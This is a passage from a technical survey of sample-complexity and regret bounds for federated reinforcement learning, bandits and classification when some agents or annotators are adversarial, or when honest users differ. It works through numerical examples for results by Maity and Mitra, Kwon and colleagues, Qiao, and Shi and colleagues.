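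We can use the two-headline problem to derive a limit on how well any policy can do, which they do not prove. Suppose the agents choose between the same two actions at every step. One action has a known mean reward, and the other is better by Δ in one world and worse by Δ in the other. A policy that picks the worse action with probability w loses wΔ at each step, or wΔ/(1 − γ) in total. Since the worse action in one world is the better one in the other, the two values of w add up to 1. Every policy therefore loses at least Δ/(2(1 − γ)) in one of the worlds. If Δ is slightly above 2(1 − γ)ε, no policy is ε-optimal in both.

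Adversaries can hide which action is better for up to α²/(4(1 − α)²Δ²) tries per agent. Inserting Δ = 2(1 − γ)ε shows that no learner reliably finds an ε-optimal policy with fewer than about

α² / (16(1 − α)²(1 − γ)²ε²)

samples per agent. If the agents follow a fixed exploration rule that tries the uncertain action with frequency λ, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/λ. For α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is about 170 samples if agents try only the uncertain action, and about 8,700 if they try it once in 50 steps.

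The upper bound is further from this limit than from the limit for values. If every estimated Q-value is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimate can be worse than the best action by up to 2e. A policy that makes this mistake at every step loses up to 2e/(1 − γ). To guarantee a policy within ε of optimal, the server therefore needs Q-values accurate to (1 − γ)ε/2. This takes 4/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as accuracy ε, or 400 times as many for γ = 0.9.

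### What transitions add

All these lower bounds use processes with a single state, where only rewards are uncertain. Uncertain transitions can make the problem harder, because a small error in a transition probability affects many later rewards.

Suppose a student in a course earns the school a reward of 1 each week and drops out with probability q at the end of the week. After that, the reward is 0. The value v of the course satisfies v = 1 + γ(1 − q)v, so

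v = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

For γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, v is 5.26, and changing q by 0.001 changes v by about 0.025. In general, if q is near 1 − γ, a small change δ in q changes v by an amount of order δ/(1 − γ)².

If each agent observes n weeks of enrolled students, the divergence between two dropout rates that differ by δ is about nδ²/(2q(1 − q)), which is of order nδ²/(1 − γ). Adversaries can therefore hide a difference of order α√((1 − γ)/n). The resulting uncertainty in the value is of order

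α / ((1 − γ)^(3/2) · √n),

larger than in the one-state bound by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ). With α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and 100 observed weeks per agent, adversaries can hide the difference between dropout rates of 0.0984 and 0.1016, which correspond to values of 5.30 and 5.22. With constants included, the error they can force for γ = 0.99 is about five times what they could achieve by disguising the mean of rewards of 0 and 1.

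The same example also gives a lower bound for learning a near-optimal policy. Suppose the school chooses once between this course and another whose known value is halfway between this course's two possible values. The right choice depends on the dropout rate, so learning a near-optimal policy requires on the order of α²/((1 − γ)³ε²) observed weeks per agent. This bound recovers one of the missing factors of 1/(1 − γ) but is still far below the upper bound.

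*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves a limit for multi-agent decision processes under a different kind of attack. A team plans a joint action, and an unknown group of compromised members can secretly replace their own parts of it. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but not the action the team actually took. Sun and Wang compare each plan's worst-case reward under such attacks with the highest reward any plan could guarantee.

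Sun and Wang show that the total shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, suppose a compromised member could ruin plan A in one world and plan B in another, but does neither while the team is learning. The data are then the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot know which plan is safe, however many episodes it observes. In federated Q-learning, by contrast, the learner can eventually find the right policy from honest agents' data. Their hard examples have only one step, so they do not show whether transitions make learning from adversarial agents harder.

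### SA or min(S, A)

If agents visit every state-action pair equally often, λ is 1/(SA), and Maity and Mitra's upper bound on the number of samples grows with SA. Kwon and colleagues' lower bound for contextual bandits grows only with min(S, A). This bound also applies here, because contextual bandits are a special case of Markov decision processes. An average loss of (1 − γ)ε per step adds up to a discounted loss of ε, so the bound becomes min(S, A) · α²/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to logarithmic factors and under the conditions of their theorem. For S = A = 100, SA is 10,000 and min(S, A) is 100.

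Part of this difference comes from how the papers measure accuracy. Kwon and colleagues average a policy's loss over all contexts, so the policy may be badly wrong in a few of them. Maity and Mitra require every Q-value to be accurate, including those for rarely visited states and for actions that no good policy would choose.

The case γ = 0, where only the current reward counts, shows how many samples this requires. An agent with T samples meets each context about T/S times. Even if all agents try the same action whenever they meet a given context, adversaries can prevent the learner from estimating that action's mean reward to within ε until T/S is of order α²/ε². Achieving this accuracy in every context therefore takes on the order of Sα²/ε² samples per agent. Finding a policy that is near-optimal in every context also takes on the order of Sα²/ε² samples per agent, because the two-headline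 problem could arise in any of them.

The additional factor of A comes from how the agents explore. In the main theorem of Maity and Mitra, every agent tries every action, so each agent divides its T/S visits to a context among A actions. They also prove a version in which different agents cover different pairs, and the server uses reports on a pair only from agents that cover it. There, λ is the lowest frequency with which any agent visits a pair it covers, and the number of agents covering the least covered pair replaces L.

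In a contextual bandit, the server can use this version to save a factor of A by giving each agent one randomly chosen action per context, which raises λ from 1/(SA) to 1/S. Only about L/A agents then cover each pair, but this hardly matters with enough agents. The theorem requires that at most a fraction α of the agents covering each pair be adversarial, which random assignment ensures, apart from small deviations, when L/A is large. Kwon and colleagues use the same idea when they show each user a single headline.

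The table compares the requirements for γ = 0, S = 100, A = 10, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and assumes there are enough agents to make chance errors negligible.

| Accuracy required | Exploration | Samples per agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Q-value | Every agent tries all actions equally often | SAα²/ε² | 25,000 |
| Every Q-value | One assigned action per context | Sα²/ε² | 2,500 |
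| Policy, on average over contexts | Any | At least min(S, A) · α²/ε² | 250 |

When actions affect the next state, assigning each agent one action per state can fail. If only hard exercises move students to the next level, a school that always sets easy ones at the first level never gathers data on the second. If there are ten levels and only one of the five exercises at each level lets students advance, fewer than one in a million agents with randomly assigned actions would reach the last level. Agents may have to vary their actions to reach all the states. The bounds above leave open whether such problems can force a penalty proportional to SA when the policy is judged only by its average performance.

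### Policy-gradient guarantees

Policy-gradient methods describe a policy by adjustable parameters instead of estimating a table of Q-values. They repeatedly move the parameters along the gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward. Jordan, Fan and colleagues (*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, 2024) take a robust average of the agents' gradient estimates. Their method tolerates adversarial fractions below one half with a trusted server and below one quarter without one. The set of adversarial agents may change between iterations.

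With a server, they prove that on the order of

√α/(√L · ε³) + 1/(Lε³)

trajectories per agent are enough to bring the expected squared length of the gradient down to ε². This formula tends to zero as L grows, but the actual requirement does not. Every agent samples a batch of N trajectories in the first iteration, and the theorem's error term, of order (α + 1/L)/N, falls to ε² only when N is at least of order α/ε².

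A policy with a small gradient can still be bad. In the two-action problem, a common policy parametrisation gives a gradient proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the probability of the worse action. The gradient is therefore almost zero for a policy that picks the worse action 99.9 percent of the time. A learner can return such a policy without any data, so the two-world argument gives no lower bound for finding a policy with a small gradient. Maity and Mitra report that the robust federated policy-gradient work they compare with proves no lower bounds either.

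## When honest users differ from one another

The limits so far are for honest users whose rewards all come from one distribution. But even people with similar tastes differ a little, and these differences can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

### Differences that longer observation cannot remove

Qiao and Valiant allow for such differences in their estimation bound. They fix a target distribution and let each honest user's rewards follow any distribution within a total variation distance of ρ from it. For clicks, the target is a click rate p, and each honest user's rate lies between p − ρ and p + ρ.

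Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.48 in one world and 0.52 in the other, and ρ = 0.02. In both worlds, every user may flip a fair coin, because 0.5 is within 0.02 of either target. Nobody lies, but the data are the same in both worlds, so any estimate misses one of the two targets by at least 0.02, no matter how many users there are or how many times each one flips.

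Adversaries add to this error. As in the case of identical honest users, they can hide a difference of α/√(2n) between the honest rates in the two worlds. The targets can lie another ρ further out on either side, so the error that no algorithm can reliably avoid is

ρ + α/(2√(2n)).

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, this is 0.0235 for 100 rewards per user and 0.0204 for 10,000. With four or more rewards per user, the differences between honest users contribute more to it than the adversaries do.

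Qiao and Valiant also show that the bound has the right order. Their estimation algorithm now searches for a range of click rates 4ρ wide, instead of a single rate, and returns its midpoint. This adds at most 3ρ to the guaranteed error, but the algorithm requires ρ as an input.

The term ρ depends on what the learner is meant to estimate. In the example, all users deviate from the target in the same direction, as might happen if a site learns from its first few thousand members and then opens to the public. If the target is only the average rate of the site's current honest users, their differences do no harm by themselves, because pooling their data gives the right average.

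Adversaries can still exploit these differences. Suppose half of all users click on a new headline at a rate of 0.45 and the other half at 0.55, and one user in ten is adversarial. If the adversaries are all in the group with the higher rate, the honest average is 0.494. If they are all in the other group, it is 0.506. The site's data are the same in both cases. In general, if the two groups' rates are ρ above and below their midpoint and a fraction α of users is adversarial, the unavoidable error is αρ/(1 − α), however long the site observes each user.

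This example also gives a lower bound for bandit algorithms. If the alternative is a headline with a known click rate of 0.5, the site cannot tell which headline honest users prefer on average, so any single policy for all users loses at least 0.0028 clicks per visit in one of the two cases. The site could avoid this loss by showing each user the headline they prefer, but it would have to learn more from each user.

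### Serving every candidate separately

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, works out how many samples such individual service requires in classification. In a speech recognition system, for example, users supply recordings of words with their correct labels. Honest users agree on the label of every recording, but they have different accents, so their recordings come from different distributions. Adversarial users may supply any recordings and labels. The learner decides how many samples to request from each user. For every honest user, it must find a classifier that mislabels less than a fraction ε of that user's recordings.

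Qiao measures the overhead, which is the total number of samples the learner needs from all users divided by the number it would need to learn from one honest user. Both ε and the failure probability are set to 0.1. The number of samples needed for one user is proportional to the VC dimension d, the largest number of recordings that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. Learning separately for each user gives an overhead roughly equal to the number of users.

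In the paper's own notation, n is the number of users and η the adversarial fraction, and the algorithm achieves an overhead of order

ηn + ln n

if n is at most a constant times d. In the letters used so far, this is αL + ln L. With 10,000 users, one percent of them adversarial, it comes to about 109, leaving out constants, compared with 9 if all are honest and 10,000 for separate learning.

The logarithm comes from learning in rounds. In each round, the algorithm looks for one classifier that agrees with all the samples from at least nine tenths of the remaining users. Qiao proves that this classifier is probably accurate for at least half of the remaining users. The algorithm tests it on new samples from each user, and those for whom it works keep it and drop out of later rounds. The number of remaining users halves each time, so there are about log₂ L rounds, each with constant-order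 overhead. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues had already proved in 2017 that a logarithmic overhead is necessary for honest users when L is proportional to d.

When only about 10αL users remain, adversaries may make up more than a tenth of them, and the algorithm learns for each remaining user separately, which accounts for the term αL.

The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this term. Suppose all honest users except one supply only a single recording whose label the learner already knows. The last honest user supplies one of d other recordings with a total probability of 4ε, each equally often, and the known recording the rest of the time. The correct labels of the d recordings are independent coin flips. A learner that guesses the labels of recordings it has not heard gets half of them wrong, so it must hear about half of the d recordings to bring its error below ε. This takes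 on the order of d/ε samples from that user. (Qiao uses a total probability of 2ε instead of 4ε. Guessing alone then gives an error of about ε, and hearing on the order of √d recordings would be enough. Doubling the probability repairs the proof for ε up to ¼.)

Each adversary imitates the last honest user by supplying the same recordings equally often, but labels them with its own coin flips. The honest user's labels are coin flips too, so the learner cannot tell which of the αL + 1 candidates is honest, no matter how many samples it requests. It therefore has to find an accurate classifier for each candidate. It cannot infer one candidate's labels from another's samples, so it needs on the order of (αL + 1)d/ε samples in total.

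A single classifier for everyone would fail even with unlimited data. Qiao gives an example in which two users supply the same recording with different labels. Neither supplies any other recording, and nobody else ever supplies that one. One of the two users is lying, and any shared classifier has to match one of their labels, so it will be wrong for the honest user half the time.

An overhead of αL, averaged over all users, is α times what one user would need alone. The corresponding factor is only α² for a click rate that all honest users share. Classification has a larger overhead here because most honest users know nothing about the disputed recordings and so cannot outvote the adversaries.

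The construction in Qiao's theorem also works for bandits if honest users differ in the contexts they show, although the theorem doesn't directly cover bandits. Suppose one honest user shows S contexts that no other honest user ever shows. The αL adversaries show them too, each with its own randomly chosen best actions. To serve the honest user, the learner has to solve αL + 1 separate problems, which takes on the order of αL · SA/ε² interactions in total. Kwon and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all honest users have the same context distribution.

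Computing time is a further obstacle. Qiao's algorithm tries every group of nine tenths of the users until it finds one whose samples all fit a single classifier. This search is hard because it includes the general problem of finding a large clique in a graph. Qiao conjectures that every efficient algorithm has an overhead almost proportional to L unless there are very few adversaries.

### A common policy and individual refinement

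Kwon and colleagues discuss a milder kind of disagreement in contextual bandits, where the value of any policy differs by at most ε₀ between any two honest users. Their robust estimators tolerate small shifts in the honest data, so they propose first running Robust MCB to find a common policy. This policy's value for each honest user is within O(ε₀ + ε) of the best possible for that user. The site would then continue learning for each user separately, starting from the common policy.

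They do not prove a lower bound for this case, but a simple example shows that pooling data may not help reduce the error below ε₀. Suppose that in every context each user has a randomly chosen favourite action that is better than the others by ε₀, and that users' favourites are independent. The values of any policy for two users differ by at most ε₀, and every policy is within ε₀ of the best for every user. But a policy within ε₀/3 of the best for a particular user must pick that user's favourites at least two thirds of the time, and other users' data contain no information about those favourites. The learner therefore needs on the order of SA/ε₀² interactions with each user, even if all are honest. With ten contexts, ten actions and ε₀ = 0.05, that is about 40,000, ignoring constants.

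In a simulation, Kwon and colleagues add small random perturbations to each user's mean reward for every context and action, then gradually increase them. Robust MCB still finds the best policy for the common preferences as long as the perturbations are small. This is an easier test than the bounds above, because random perturbations largely cancel when many users' data are combined. The experiment also evaluates the policy only on the common preferences, so it does not test the individual refinement.

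If users fall into a few groups with different tastes, a site could try to cluster them and pool data within each cluster. Kwon and colleagues object that adversaries can behave so differently from one another that the number of clusters grows in proportion to L, whereas existing methods need it to be small. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (2023) studies linear bandits in which corrupted users imitate ordinary preferences and falsify their rewards only in some rounds. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reports that the regret of RCLUB-WCU, an algorithm for this problem, matches the lower bound's growth in T up to logarithmic factors. The comparison does not cover how regret grows with the share of corrupted users.

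Small deviations can also add up over time without any adversaries. *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models* (2023) allows users' expected rewards to deviate from a linear model by up to ε*. In one special case, its upper bound on regret contains the term ε*T√(d log T), so the guarantee allows a loss in every round that does not shrink with more data, much like the term ρ in estimation.

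### Several imperfect sources of preferences

A developer who trains a model on human preferences may collect labels from several annotators, none of whom judges exactly as the developer intends. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its current policy and a fixed reference policy, and each of M sources reports which result it prefers.

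An ideal judge would prefer the learner's result to the reference with a certain probability. Each source may deviate from that probability, and the deviation may depend on everything that has happened so far, but each source's deviations must total at most ω over all episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner's result to the reference, summed over episodes.

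If the learner knows how actions affect the next state and rewards depend linearly on d features, Shi and colleagues achieve regret of order

d√(K/M) + dω,

up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω.

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two actions. The ideal judge prefers the better action's result to the reference with probability ½ + ω/K, and the other action's result with probability ½. Every source chooses its label by flipping a fair coin in every episode. A source therefore deviates from the ideal judge only when the learner picks the better action, and then only by ω/K, so its deviations total at most ω. The labels contain no information about which action is better, so counting wrong choices as in the linear-bandit lower bound gives a regret of at least ω/2 in one of the two possible worlds, however many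 sources there are.

With a million episodes and ω = 100, the two terms in the lower bound are equal at M = K/ω² = 100 annotators, and adding more brings little benefit. An ω of 100 is a strict limit, since it allows each annotator an average deviation of only 0.0001 per comparison. If an annotator's taste differs from the ideal judge's by a fixed amount ρ in every comparison, ω is ρK and the lower bound becomes ρK/2. The learner then loses on the order of ρ per episode, however many episodes there are, as in Qiao and Valiant's estimation problem. Shi and colleagues note that regret can therefore grow more slowly than K only if the average deviation per episode tends to zero.

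Regret also depends on how the algorithm combines labels. Shi and colleagues argue, using earlier results on corrupted linear bandits, that a standard algorithm that treats all labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K. In the example, that is 100,000 instead of a few hundred, again ignoring constants. Their own algorithm gives less weight to episodes whose comparisons it can't yet predict well from other data, because distorted labels do the most damage in those episodes. Setting these weights requires an upper bound on ω.

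When the learner must also learn how actions affect the next state, the upper bound gains a term of order √K that does not shrink as the number of sources M grows. All sources judge the same pair of results, so a hundred sources provide no more information about transitions than one. The lower bound has no such term, which leaves a gap between the two bounds when there are many sources.

These results do not take advantage of an honest majority. The weights apply to whole episodes and treat all sources alike, so the algorithm in effect learns from the average label. If one annotator in twenty reversed every label and the rest were perfect, the total error in the average label could reach K/20, and the regret bound would grow linearly with K. In linear bandits, where the honest agents share one reward distribution, the median used by Mitra and colleagues limits the regret added by such a minority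 to order α√(dT).
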